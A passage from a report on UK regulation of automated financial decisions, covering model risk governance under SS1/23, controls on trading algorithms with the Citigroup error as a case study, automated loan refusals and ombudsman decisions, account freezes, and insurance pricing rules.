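The PRA also expects directors to challenge the outputs of the most important models and to understand when those models become unreliable. A bank should assess itself against the principles at least once a year and tell its board about any gaps.

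A senior manager has overall responsibility for the framework, and their Statement of Responsibilities must record this. The PRA wants this manager to be the most senior person responsible for the risks from the bank's models, who at many banks will be the chief risk officer. The people who own, build and use each model also remain responsible for it, so a head of lending cannot blame the chief risk officer for a credit model that the lending business misused.

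### Which firms SS1/23 covers

SS1/23 applies only to UK banks, building societies and large investment firms that have the PRA's permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The PRA had consulted on a wider scope but narrowed it in the final policy, *PS6/23* (2023). Deloitte's *From Principle to Practice* says the PRA would clarify the position of other banks once it had made progress on its separate rules for smaller banks. So far, the PRA has told these other banks only that they may find the principles useful.

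Insurers and credit unions are also outside the scope. An insurer that calculates its capital with an approved internal model must validate that model under separate rules, but those rules do not cover the model that prices a car insurance policy. Only the insurer's general duties on governance, senior managers and the treatment of customers apply to the pricing model.

Non-bank lenders, such as the hypothetical one that refused 2,600 people after a new program misread weekly wages, have no prudential supervisor to apply SS1/23 to them. If that lender and a large bank used identical models to refuse the same applicant, only the bank would have to show a supervisor a model inventory and an independent validation. The FCA could still criticise the lender for weak controls, but it would have to rely on general rules.

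### One model from inventory to withdrawal

Suppose a bank within the scope of SS1/23 builds a credit model that, like the lender's, uses a separate program to read applicants' income from their bank statements. The head of personal loans becomes the model owner and enters the model in the inventory. The entry covers the model's purpose, its known weaknesses, the range of data for which it should work and the people who will validate it. The inventory should also help the bank see which models and data sources depend on one another, so it ought to show that the credit model relies on the income program.

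The income program is probably a model if it uses machine learning to recognise wages. If it applies fixed rules, such as adding up payments from an employer, it may be ordinary software. The PRA still expects documented controls over such software, and the bank should consider treating it like a model if it is complex and materially affects decisions.

The developers then test the credit model on past applications and, where practicable, compare it with at least one alternative, called a challenger model. A separate team of validators reviews the theory, data and code. The validators should not have helped build the model or benefit from its approval, and in a bank of this kind they report to different managers from the developers. They make a recommendation to the committee or individual with authority to approve the model. The approver must ensure that the bank acts on the changes the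 validators ask for.

| Stage | Who is accountable | What they have to ensure |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Model owner | The entry is accurate and the model is in the right tier |
| Development | Developers | They have tested and documented the model to the bank's standards |
| Validation | Independent validators | Their opinion on whether the model suits its purpose is objective |
| Approval | The designated committee or individual | The bank acts on the validators' recommendations |
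| Use | Model users | They use the model as intended and allow for its limits |
| Monitoring | Model owner, with users and validators | Performance stays within the limits the board accepted |
| Restriction or withdrawal | Whoever the bank's policy names | The bank limits or stops a model with serious faults |

Firms keep a withdrawn model in the inventory because the reasons for dropping it may help the developers of the next model.

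These steps would have given the bank several chances to catch the fault in the wage data. The PRA expects banks to compare results before and after any material change to a model. If the bank had treated the new income program as such a change and run it beside the old one on 100 applications, somebody would have seen the recorded income of weekly-paid applicants fall by about three quarters. The PRA also expects banks to verify the data that goes into a model, and a sudden drop in average income would have been hard to miss. But a report on borrowers' repayments would have looked as healthy at the bank as it did at the lender. The process works only if the technology team knows that its new program feeds a credit model and somebody judges the change to be "material".

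The PRA requires every model to have a named owner, but it lets each bank decide who can switch a model off. An owner whose bonus depends on the volume of lending may hesitate to switch off a model that approves a lot of loans. The PRA notes that model risk staff need enough standing in the bank to be effective, including the authority to restrict a model's use. A sensible bank would let the head of model risk suspend a model without the owner's consent.

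A bank that buys a model from a supplier must satisfy itself that the model has been validated to the bank's own standards. It should then monitor the model using results from its own customers.

### Models that nobody can fully explain

The PRA distinguishes between interpretability, which is how easily a person can predict what a model will do, and explainability, which is how far its workings can be put into non-technical language. SS1/23 permits models that score badly on either but treats them as riskier, so a bank may put them in a higher tier and test them more thoroughly. This is a reasonable compromise for a credit model with 200 variables, but it works less well for a large language model, which has billions of parameters, may give different answers to the same question and usually belongs to another company.

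In October 2025 the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025) met heads of model risk from ten banks and building societies and concluded that early experiments with AI had exposed gaps in how banks classify, list, monitor and validate their models. Later that month, in slides for a discussion with the chief risk officers of 21 firms, the PRA (2025) asked whether frameworks built under SS1/23 were sufficient for AI.

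The Bank of England held three further roundtables in late 2025, one each for global banks, UK-focused banks and insurers. According to its February summary (Bank of England, 2026), several participants praised SS1/23 as pragmatic and most saw no need yet for detailed AI rules. But several also said that their traditional approach to validation could not continue unchanged as generative AI and AI agents spread. That approach depends on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, which they considered unworkable for increasingly complex systems. They suggested more emphasis on testing, monitoring and "guardrails" around the results of the whole system.

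Firms also need to decide what counts as the model. A bank's complaints assistant might combine a supplier's language model, the bank's own instructions and a search tool that finds the relevant policy. Members of a Bank of England advisory group discussed how SS1/23 applies to each part (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). If the bank validates only the language model, an employee could rewrite the instructions and change how the assistant treats thousands of customers without validation.

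The firms have an interest in this argument because explaining models is slow and expensive, but they are right that nobody can validate a large language model by following its calculations. Pretending to do so would not make a bank safer. A bank can learn a good deal from testing results. For example, it can give the assistant the same complaint 50 times to see whether the answer varies, or change only the customer's age to see whether the outcome changes. It can also prevent the assistant from rejecting any claim for more than £500.

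However, testing a system's results requires knowing what the right results were, and a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid unless it deliberately lends to a few of them and accepts some losses. A lender that knows only that its system is right 98 per cent of the time also cannot properly give a refused applicant the information that Article 22C requires. The reasoning a language model writes out may not be how it reached its answer, although one consortium member said that firms can follow this reasoning to trace the model's decisions. For decisions about people, a firm therefore needs to be able to identify the facts that determined the result, even if it cannot explain every calculation. If a system doesn't allow this, the firm can use it to sort letters or draft replies but should not use it to refuse loans.

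### What trading rules require of particular people

Trading firms have relied on limits for years, because a trading algorithm can send thousands of orders before a person can review any of them. The main rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, which the UK kept after leaving the EU. The FCA adds its own rules in chapter MAR 7A of its handbook, and the PRA has further rules and a supervisory statement, SS5/18, for the firms it supervises.

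A person designated by senior management must authorise any algorithm that leads to trades before the firm uses it or substantially updates it. The firm must test whether the algorithm behaves as intended, on a system separate from the one it trades on. It must also be able to tell what each material change to the software was, when it was made, and who made and approved it. The *Testing and deployment* chapter of the PRA's SS5/18 adds that the testers should not have worked on the code, and that each variation of an algorithm, such as a regional version, needs its own tests and approval.

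The FCA makes approving an algorithm a certified role, so the firm must check that the person who does it is fit for the job. The FCA's *SYSC 27.8 Definitions of the FCA certification functions* extends the role to people with significant responsibility for managing how an algorithm is monitored, and to those who decide whether it complies with the firm's obligations. These rules apply even if the firm bought the algorithm from somebody else.

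The FCA also addresses who counts as the approver when several people sign off an algorithm. If a trader approves the strategy and a risk officer approves the limits, both have approved the algorithm. If a junior employee and a director sign off the same point, only the director counts if the firm's procedures require the director to review the junior's decision in detail. Otherwise, both count. A firm therefore cannot shift responsibility from the person who did the checking by adding the signature of a superior who did not have to review the decision in detail. JD Supra's *UK Prudential Regulator Confirms Algorithmic Trading Expectations* (2018) reports that the PRA clarified in 2018 that each department should sign off only the risks relevant to its role.

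While the algorithm is running, RTS 6 requires automatic limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages the firm sends to an exchange. The firm may send a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances, after the risk management function has verified it and a designated individual has authorised it. The trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk team that does not report to the trader must both monitor the algorithm in real time, and alerts must reach them within five seconds.

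The firm must also have a "kill switch" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. To use it selectively, the firm has to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client each order came from. In SS5/18, the PRA (2018) expects someone to own the kill-switch controls and a senior manager to be responsible for algorithmic trading as a whole. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys notes that firms must assess their own compliance once a year and that senior management must review the result.

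Firms do not always meet these standards, even in algorithmic trading, where the rules are the most specific in this field. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined a sample of firms that trade mainly with their own money. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the weaknesses it found included unclear responsibility for trading controls, inconsistent records of tests and compliance staff with uneven technical knowledge. The FCA asked two firms for attestations, or formal confirmations that they would make progress, according to its response to a freedom of information request (2025).

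The plan to take the certification regime out of the 2000 Act will probably change how firms check the people who approve algorithms. It should not end the duty to designate an approver, because that duty comes from RTS 6, which is separate legislation.

### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup's London trading company wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the one for their value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the error created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

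The trader checked the size of the order. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the screen normally multiplied the number of units by the previous day's closing price. That morning the price data was missing, so the system used a price of minus one and displayed minus 58 million. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected to see. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader did not look at them.

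A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were "hard blocks", which stopped an order outright. Most were "soft" warnings. The system allowed the trader to dismiss all the soft warnings without reading them, and the trader did so. A final box showed that the remaining basket was worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the basket | Value |
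|---|---|
| The trader intended to sell | $58 million |
| The trader entered | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks in the order system stopped | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected at once | $7 billion |
| The trading algorithm received | $189 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended during the sale | $163 billion |
| Citigroup sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

The algorithm spread the sales over the day, which is the main reason Citigroup did not sell far more. Even so, Citigroup lost $48 million, and one index of European shares fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the first sales. The trader noticed an unexpected position on another screen at 9.07 and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9.10, about 14 minutes after placing it.

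The staff employed to watch for such errors did not catch this one. The team that normally monitored the desk was on leave, and its replacement did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. It contacted other desks to ask why the market was falling. A second team, whose software had filtered out most of the alerts, raised the problem by email 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order and followed up four hours later.

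Both regulators fined Citigroup, but no individual, in notices dated 17 May 2024. The FCA fined it £27.8 million for failures of care and control and for breaching the rule in MAR 7A on preventing erroneous orders. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) imposed a further £33.9 million. Both fines were reduced by 30 per cent because Citigroup settled. This was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA.

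The regulators concentrated on Citigroup's controls, although a trader's mistake had started the incident. A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but nobody had installed one in London. Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. In March 2020 staff had raised this threshold from 5 to 15 per cent because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it for more than two years. Citigroup fixed both problems within a fortnight of the error. The PRA considered the failures more serious because it had repeatedly told the company that its trading controls were poor.

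Automatic controls stopped or suspended about 94 per cent of the basket by value, while the soft warnings and the monitoring teams stopped none of it. The case supports the view of the roundtable participants who wanted more emphasis on guardrails. But people choose the limits, and they had set some too high and left out the most important one. Responsibility for an automatic control includes checking periodically that it would still work.

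### Whether lending and claims could have named approvers

The FCA could require lenders and insurers to name the person who approves a system for deciding loans or claims. Its guidance on certified roles already mentions people who run units that decide credit applications or process insurance claims. But they are certified because they manage a significant business, and the role does not require them to approve the model. Large banks have an approval authority under SS1/23, so a new rule would add most at non-bank lenders and insurers.

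Other parts of the trading rules would transfer quite easily to lending. A lender could record who changed its credit system and who approved the change, test each new version separately, and set limits that trigger a pause. For example, if the refusal rate for weekly-paid applicants rose by more than ten percentage points in a week, the system could stop refusing them and send their applications to staff. The invented lender wrongly refused about 120 people a week, so such a limit might have reduced the number harmed from 2,600 to about 120.

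The controls used for trading algorithms would be harder to apply to lending. A trading algorithm is fairly easy to identify because it sends orders to a market, but a loan decision may depend on a credit bureau's score, a fraud check, an income program and a set of fixed rules. A rule for lending would have to specify which of these need an approver. A lender may also take a year to discover bad loans, whereas a trading firm can see its losses within minutes. Some harms, such as worse treatment of one ethnic group, are hard to set limits on when the lender does not record its customers' ethnicity.

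Stopping an automated system can itself hurt customers. If an insurer switches off the system that pays claims, people with flooded homes have to wait, whereas other firms usually continue to trade when one trading firm cancels its orders. RTS 6 requires trading firms to plan for an orderly shutdown. An insurer would need a similar plan, with enough trained staff to take over, although many firms adopted automation so that they could employ fewer of those staff.

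The largest obstacle may be political. The regulators never created the certified role for AI staff that they considered in 2022, and they are now trying to make certification lighter. Requiring firms to name an approver for any system that makes significant decisions about customers, whatever its technology, would fit the FCA's principles better than a rule about AI. But it would still add to firms' burdens at a time when the government wants to reduce them.

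A named approver would also achieve little alone. Citigroup's trading algorithm performed as the company expected, so whoever had approved it may have done the job properly. The mistake entered through the order system that fed the algorithm, and the PRA criticised Citigroup for testing its systems separately, without following an order through all of them. The invented lender had the same weakness, since its credit model worked correctly but received the wrong income figures. If the FCA adopted the trading rules for lending, it should make the approver responsible for changes to the data a model receives as well as for the model.

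## Automated decisions on loans and bank accounts

Nobody in the UK has a right to borrow money. A bank can turn down a customer who has never missed a payment, and neither a regulator nor an ombudsman will normally order it to lend. But the bank and its managers answer for how they made the decision, including whether they used the right data and whether they treated the applicant fairly when she objected.

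### From application to refusal

Suppose the woman whose bank refused her a £6,000 loan within seconds had wanted to repay it over four years at 9.9 per cent interest, or about £151 a month. She typed in her income, rent and job, and the bank added her credit file and current account history.

The FCA's *CONC 5.2A Creditworthiness assessment* contains the main rules on how the bank uses this information. A lender must make a reasonable assessment of a customer before it lends to her or significantly raises her credit limit. It must consider credit risk, the risk that she will not repay on time, and affordability risk, the risk that she cannot repay without borrowing more, missing other bills she is bound to pay or badly damaging her finances. The lender generally cannot rely on her word alone for her income. It may use statistical averages to estimate her essential spending, unless it has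 reason to suspect that they do not fit her, for example because she has more children than the households used to calculate them.

FCA rules allow banks to automate these assessments. The Complaints Commissioner (2024), who reviews complaints about the FCA, confirmed this after a man who had been refused a credit card objected to decisions by "bots".

The rules protect people who get loans much more than people who are refused them. They require lenders to assess customers before lending, so a lender that refuses someone after a cursory check has probably not broken them. In *DRN-5954784*, a 2026 Financial Ombudsman Service decision, a customer argued that the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) had refused him automatically without the reasonable assessment that CONC requires. The ombudsman replied that RBS had turned him down at a "pre-application" stage, so there was no application to assess.

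Next, the bank's model compares the woman with past borrowers and estimates her chance of defaulting at 9 per cent. The bank decides on commercial grounds whether that is too high. If it earns £500 from a loan like hers when the borrower repays and loses £4,500 when the borrower defaults, it breaks even when one borrower in ten defaults. To leave a margin, it refuses anyone whose estimated chance of defaulting is above 8 per cent, including her.

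About 91 in every 100 people with her score would have repaid. The bank can therefore refuse someone who would have repaid even when its model works correctly, and she cannot prove a fault by showing that she has always paid her debts. The head of lending answers to the FCA for the cut-off and its effects. Other executives may answer for the model and the data, as they did at the invented lender that misread weekly wages.

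If the bank relied on a credit reference agency's information when it refused her application, the Consumer Credit Act 1974 requires it to tell her so and name the agency. Because no human took part in the decision, data protection law also entitles her to information about it. Under the Consumer Duty, the bank should also consider how to help her pursue her goal another way, perhaps by directing her to MoneyHelper, a free guidance service.

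### Discrimination across many applications

The Equality Act 2010 applies at every step. A lender may not refuse someone because of their race, sex, disability or religion, among other characteristics. It must also avoid indirect discrimination, which happens when a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the lender cannot show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. As a partial exception, lenders may consider age when they assess risk, provided they use relevant information from a source they can reasonably rely on.

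Suppose the bank's model treats income from part-time work as less reliable, and approves 80 of every 100 men but only 68 of every 100 women. Avoiding bad debts is a legitimate aim. But if the bank could halve the gap by changing how it treats part-time income, with one extra default in every thousand loans, it would struggle to show that the present rule is proportionate.

An applicant who sues a bank for discrimination has to establish facts from which a judge could infer discrimination before the bank has to disprove it. She sees only her own refusal, and one rejection email will rarely be enough to support that inference.

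The ombudsman cannot fill this gap. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6199135* (2026), Bank of Scotland had refused a man a £29,000 car loan, and he suspected that his age was the reason. The ombudsman found no evidence for this but explained that only a court can decide whether a firm has broken the law. An ombudsman can ask a bank for its reasons in confidence and check that nobody entered an applicant's country of birth into the model. But these checks cannot show whether postcodes have much the same effect, because the pattern appears only when somebody compares thousands of applicants. The lender has the data to make that comparison, and the FCA can demand the results.

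### Human review, complaints and the ombudsman

A refused applicant can start by asking for a person to look at her case, which sometimes gets the refusal overturned. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's decision *DRN-5242765*, Bank of Scotland's automated system refused a man a credit card and an employee then approved it. The bank said it did not know how the system had reached its decision, although it had told applicants that it would give them a reason. The ombudsman awarded him £100 on top of the £40 the bank had offered. He later learned more through a subject access request, a formal request for the personal data an organisation holds about someone.

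However, a reviewer may have little freedom. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5720066*, about another RBS customer, the ombudsman accepted that any human intervention would still be subject to the bank's lending policy. A reviewer bound by that policy can correct the woman's income if the model used the wrong figure, but will refuse her again if the 9 per cent estimate is sound and the policy forbids loans with an estimate above 8 per cent.

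The ombudsman in that case thought RBS would have offered a human review after a full application, but the customer had only used its eligibility checker. These checkers are useful because they leave no mark on a credit file that other lenders can see. But a lender could use one to refuse people before its duties seem to begin. Under data protection law, the effect of a decision on the person matters, so a lender that denied someone a review because the check was "pre-application" would be taking a legal risk.

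If the review fails, she can complain to the bank, which usually has eight weeks to reply, and then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service. Its ombudsmen decide what is fair and reasonable in each case, and two of them reached different results on similar facts.

In *DRN-5146289*, a Financial Ombudsman Service decision from late 2024, a website had told Miss M that she was pre-approved for an M&S Bank credit card, but the bank's system refused her twice, first because she had locked her credit file and then because her score was too low. Staff told her they could do nothing about an automated decision. The ombudsman accepted the low score as a sufficient reason to refuse her, but found that M&S should have offered a manual review and directed her to independent help. The ombudsman ordered the bank to carry out the review and pay Miss M £100, but did not order it to lend. She awarded nothing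 for the interest Miss M might have saved with the card, because there was no clear evidence of that loss.

The Financial Ombudsman Service reached the opposite conclusion in *DRN-5672581*, from the summer of 2025. In its guide, HSBC told applicants that they had "the right to ask" for a member of staff to review an automated refusal. HSBC turned down Mr M's request for a review because his case was "clear cut". The ombudsman agreed with the bank, reasoning that the right to ask for a review did not entitle Mr M to one and that reviews with almost no chance of success would waste employees' time.

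The M&S decision follows data protection law more closely than the HSBC decision, which did not discuss it. Article 22C now requires a firm to let people obtain human intervention, even in cases the firm considers clear-cut. The HSBC ombudsman also wrote that Mr M was responsible for making sure the bank and the credit reference agencies held correct information about him. That is practical advice, but the UK GDPR makes organisations responsible for the accuracy of the data they use.

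The Financial Ombudsman Service is most useful when it asks questions that a customer could not. In its decision *DRN-5829763*, M&S Bank had twice refused Mr J a card because it could not verify his income. It had compared the figure with agency data and with a range modelled from his age, employment status and other demographic details, but had never let him prove what he earned. The bank repeatedly said that he would have failed its internal scoring anyway, but when the ombudsman pressed it for the reason, it admitted that this was a mistake and he had not failed. The ombudsman thought the income looked ordinary and awarded £200, but again would not order the bank to provide a card.

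| Route | What the applicant may get | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | A corrected decision, possibly an approval | The reviewer may have to follow the same lending policy |
| Complaint to the lender | An explanation, an apology or compensation | The lender is judging its own conduct |
| Financial Ombudsman Service | Compensation, or an order for a step such as a manual review | It will not order a loan or reveal the lending criteria |
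| Court | Damages, or an order to comply with data protection law | She needs a legal claim and may face costs |

### Why the customer cannot sue the manager

A customer who rejects the ombudsman's decision can still go to court, but unfair treatment alone does not give her a legal claim, and she has no loan contract to enforce. She could bring a discrimination claim, normally within six months, and a judge can award damages for injured feelings as well as lost money. If the bank breached data protection law, she could also claim compensation, including for distress, or ask the court to order the bank to do the review it owed her.

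Section 138D of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets private individuals sue a firm for losses caused by breaches of many FCA rules. These include the consumer credit rules in CONC, so the section can help a borrower whose lender gave her a loan she could not afford. It does little for someone who was refused a loan, because a refusal does not breach the creditworthiness rules. The FCA also chose not to let customers sue under this section for breaches of the Consumer Duty.

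All these claims are against the bank. The senior managers regime gives the FCA and the PRA power to punish the lending director, but it creates no duty to individual applicants. Section 138D covers breaches by authorised firms, and the director is not one. Even if the FCA fined the director for ignoring a faulty model, the applicant could not sue the director on the basis of that fine. A manager who personally deceived or discriminated against a customer might be liable under the general law, but that liability does not come from being a senior manager.

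This division mostly helps customers, since a bank can afford to compensate thousands of people and its lending director cannot. It also means the people harmed have no say in whether anyone is held accountable. The man who complained about bots learned only that the FCA had passed his information to its supervisors. The Complaints Commissioner was satisfied that the supervisors had considered it but could not tell him what they did.

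### Which explanations help people find mistakes

Mills (2026) argued in *The Mills Review* that consumers will need to be able to understand and challenge decisions made with AI, especially when things go wrong. Banks usually tell refused applicants very little, on the grounds that their lending criteria are commercially sensitive. Ombudsmen accept this, partly because applicants who knew the criteria could tailor their applications to fit.

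In *Credit where credit is due*, an FCA research note, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested whether fuller explanations would help. They recruited 8,860 UK adults online and showed each of them five invented credit applications, each with an algorithm's decision. Two decisions were correct. The other three were wrongful refusals: one used a false record of a debt collection account, one relied too heavily on a single fact, and one ignored the applicant's £280,000 income. Participants had to accept or challenge each decision, and earned money for right answers.

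The researchers randomly gave each person one of four explanations. The simplest, the data explanation, listed all the data available to the algorithm, where it came from and how the applicant compared with past applicants. Another showed only the factors the algorithm had used, how important each was and whether it counted for or against the applicant. A third combined elements of both, and the fullest added the exact rule behind the decision. The table gives the share of correct judgements with the data explanation and the percentage-point change with each of the others.

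| Decision | Data | Factors | Data and factors | Data, factors and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used a false record | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Relied too much on one fact | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Ignored a relevant fact | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| All five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |

Learning more about how the algorithm worked made people worse at noticing that it performed poorly. It also made them more confident. Of those with the data explanation, 72 per cent felt able to challenge a wrong decision, and the figure was four to six points higher in the other groups. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the rule checked whether the algorithm had followed it but not whether the rule was sensible. They did not design the experiment to test this hypothesis.

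The experiment was easier than real life in some ways. The researchers warned participants that the algorithm could make errors, and more than half of its decisions were wrong. Participants could challenge a decision with a click, while a real customer may have to write a letter and wait two months. Every group received some explanation, so the results do not show how any of the explanations compares with having none. The algorithm was also a simple decision tree, and people might respond differently to explanations of a more complex model.

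Still, the results weaken the banks' case for secrecy. More than nine in ten participants spotted the false record whichever explanation they were given, and even the simplest one gave them far more information than M&S or HSBC gave their applicants. A bank can tell an applicant what income and debts it recorded for her without publishing the weight of each factor or the cut-off. The information most likely to reveal a data error is therefore also among the least commercially sensitive. Errors in the model's logic are harder to spot. About half the participants missed the ignored income even with the most helpful explanation, so the bank has to find those errors itself.

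### When a bank freezes an account

A bank that freezes an account usually suspects fraud or money laundering. Most banks use algorithms to flag suspicious transactions, according to the law firm Collyer Bristow. Even an accurate system flags many innocent people. Suppose one in every 1,000 of a bank's 5 million customers is a criminal. If the system flags 90 per cent of the criminals and 0.5 per cent of everyone else, someone will have to distinguish 4,500 criminals from about 25,000 innocent customers.

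A bank that suspects a criminal is deceiving its customer can fairly easily check by ringing her and asking about the payment. Even then, it might not explain what triggered the check. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5630628* (2025), NatWest's system blocked a man's payment for two CDs. The ombudsman accepted that staff might be unable to give specific reasons, because the system relied on patterns in vast numbers of transactions, and that details could help fraudsters evade it. He did not uphold the complaint.

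When a bank suspects a customer of handling criminal money, it must send a suspicious activity report to the National Crime Agency, and the law restricts what it can tell the customer. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, an employee who reveals the report can commit the crime of "tipping off" if doing so is likely to prejudice an investigation. Euronews' *Customers with blocked accounts are the ones being stung in the fight* (2020), an opinion article, argued that banks therefore tend to tell customers nothing and sometimes hold their money indefinitely. A bank risks prosecution if it fails to report a real criminal, but it often faces little penalty for freezing an innocent person's account because the law protects it from liability when a suspicion proves unfounded.

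The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6090137* shows how hard such a freeze is to challenge. In September 2025 HSBC blocked a small vehicle exporter's account, which held about £90,000, and asked about a £5,000 payment the company had received in February. The published decision does not record whether an automated alert prompted the review. The director sent invoices and offered more information, but the block lasted six months. He said the company lost projects worth around £120,000 and that he could not pay his mortgage. HSBC gave its full reasons to the ombudsman in confidence. She found them legitimate, noted that the invoices did not match the payment, and awarded nothing. The decision does not directly address the director's argument that holding the whole balance over a single £5,000 payment was disproportionate.

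Courts have given customers little more help. In *Yasin Al-Yasin v Starling Bank Limited* (2025), a disabled man without a lawyer asked the High Court to stop Starling from closing his two accounts, fearing he would lose access to his benefit payments. The bank had refused to give its reasons, but on the day of the hearing its barrister told the judge that the National Crime Agency had confirmed a suspicious activity report about the account. The judge refused the injunction, holding that this was enough to show suspicion under the bank's terms, subject to a sworn statement. The benefit payment had arrived, and the man had already transferred it to his daughter. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *High Court refuses customer's interim mandatory injunction application to unfreeze bank account* describes a similar refusal in a 2023 case against Santander as part of a trend.

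Parliament has strengthened the rules on closing accounts, though not on freezing them. *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (HM Treasury, 2025) normally require a bank that closes an account opened since 28 April 2026 to give 90 days' notice and reasons specific enough for the customer to understand. The duty does not apply if the bank reasonably suspects a link with serious crime, so it does not help customers whom a bank wrongly suspects.

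Secrecy limits human review even when the reviewer is careful. An employee can examine the alert, but the customer may have the document that would resolve it and not know the bank needs it. A customer who has just sold a car for £14,000 will know to send the receipt only if the bank asks about the payment. HSBC's questions to the exporter show that a bank can ask about a transaction without explaining its suspicions. Banks should ask such questions as early as the law allows.

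The bank can also limit the damage while it investigates. The Proceeds of Crime Act allows banks to make payments below a set amount from a suspect account without first seeking consent, which may be enough for food or part of the rent. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Frozen accounts and blocked payments* says ombudsmen consider whether restrictions were proportionate and likely to cause financial harm. Customers can take a complaint about restrictions to the service if the bank has not answered it within 15 days. The bank's money laundering reporting officer, a senior manager whom the FCA must approve, is accountable to the FCA for how the bank handles its suspicions. Customers who do not know why the bank froze their accounts cannot point out the error, so the officer could have staff review a sample of freezes each week and count the mistaken ones.

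## Automated insurance pricing, underwriting and claims

The main decisions an insurer makes about a customer are what to charge, whether to offer cover and on what terms, and how much to pay when the customer claims. Software normally sets the price of car or home insurance without anyone at the insurer checking the quote. Where health matters, as in life insurance, software handles the simple applications and specialist staff called underwriters handle the difficult ones. For claims, insurers commonly let software approve payments but leave refusals to people.

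Unlike a refused borrower, an insurance policyholder has a contract, so she can sue for the money if the insurer wrongly refuses her claim.

### How software builds a price

Car insurance prices start with the expected claims cost, the insurer's estimate of what it will pay in claims over the year for an average customer with the same characteristics as the applicant. The insurer calculates this using a model based on past claims and facts about the driver, the car and the area. It then adds its other costs and makes commercial adjustments. The table shows an invented quote.

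| Part of the price | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 8% chance of a claim averaging £3,500 | £280 |
| Theft | 1% chance of a claim averaging £9,000 | £90 |
| Windscreens and other small claims | 10% chance of a claim averaging £300 | £30 |
| Running costs and profit | Set by the insurer | £85 |
| Commercial adjustment | A discount to rank higher on a comparison website | −£10 |
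| Insurance premium tax | 12% of £475 | £57 |
| **Quote** | | **£532** |

The insurer can later check the first three rows against the claims it paid. It cannot check the commercial adjustment this way, because that depends on how customers shop rather than how they drive. For example, an insurer may charge less to someone comparing ten quotes than to someone who rarely looks elsewhere.

People control the pricing system by choosing its data, limiting its prices and approving new versions. Because nobody considers the individual quote, the price is solely automated under data protection law. It is less clear whether it is also a significant decision. A driver quoted £532 can try another insurer, but a driver whose cheapest quote is £2,900 may have to give up the car, because the law requires motor insurance. The second driver has a much better argument for an explanation and a human review.

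### Fair value

The FCA regulates whether customers get reasonable value, though it does not approve prices. Chapter 4 of its product governance rules, PROD 4, requires the firm that designs an insurance product to decide whom it is for, check that it offers those customers fair value and keep checking after the launch. In a March 2026 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Insurance* (2026), Treasury minister Lucy Rigby defined fair value as a reasonable price compared with the overall benefits a customer can expect. An insurer would struggle to show that a £40 policy for lost keys is fair value if it pays £250 to one customer in 100, because the average customer gets back only £2.50.

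Averages are less informative when a model gives every customer a different price. A home insurer might pay out 65p in claims for each pound of premium overall, but only 40p for customers over 75 who renew by post. PROD 4 requires firms to monitor price and value for different groups, so this insurer should find the gap and be able to explain it. The rules do not require an equal margin on every policy, and the expense of handling letters may account for some of the gap.

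The FCA has relaxed parts of PROD 4. *Regulatory Priorities* (2026), its February report on its expectations of insurers, notes that firms now have more flexibility over how often they review products. This makes sense for a policy that rarely changes. But Burning Cost, an insurance pricing blog that promotes its own software, describes models that are retrained on new data every month, so a model could change 12 times between yearly reviews. An insurer with such a model should review value whenever the model or its results change materially. The blog also reports a 2024 FCA finding that most fair value assessments were too general to show how different groups fared.

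### A manager's signature on renewal prices

Home and motor insurers used to raise many customers' prices at each renewal, a practice called price walking. A driver might pay £300 in the first year, £345 in the second and £400 in the third, while a new customer with the same car and record still paid £300. Since January 2022, FCA rules have barred firms from charging a renewing customer more than they would charge an equivalent new one.

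The FCA also required one senior manager at each firm to attest, by 31 March each year, that the firm had complied with the pricing rules throughout the previous calendar year. The manager also had to confirm that the firm was satisfied that its prices did not discriminate against longer-standing customers. At firms outside the senior managers regime, a director signed instead. The FCA's *Data Decommissioning (No 2) Instrument 2025* (2025) abolished the attestation from 1 August 2025 but left the pricing ban in place. The last attestations therefore covered 2024.

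No manager could examine 600,000 renewal prices, but the ban came with a test that a computer could run on all of them. The insurer could run each renewing customer's details through its new-customer pricing system on the same day and compare the two prices. If 1,200 people had a higher renewal price, the manager could find out why and have the firm refund them. The attestation made no allowance for small errors, so a manager who knew about those 1,200 cases could not honestly have signed it without telling the FCA.

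The part about longer-standing customers dealt with a subtler problem, which is that a model can charge loyal customers more even if it has no record of how long they have been customers. For example, it might charge more for an old version of a policy, held mostly by people who bought it years ago. Checking the list of factors in the model would not reveal this, but every insurer has the data to find it by comparing prices by length of custom.

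The manager's signature was useful in this case because the manager could obtain good evidence before signing. An attestation that "our model is fair" would be much less useful, because it would be an opinion that the FCA would have trouble proving false.

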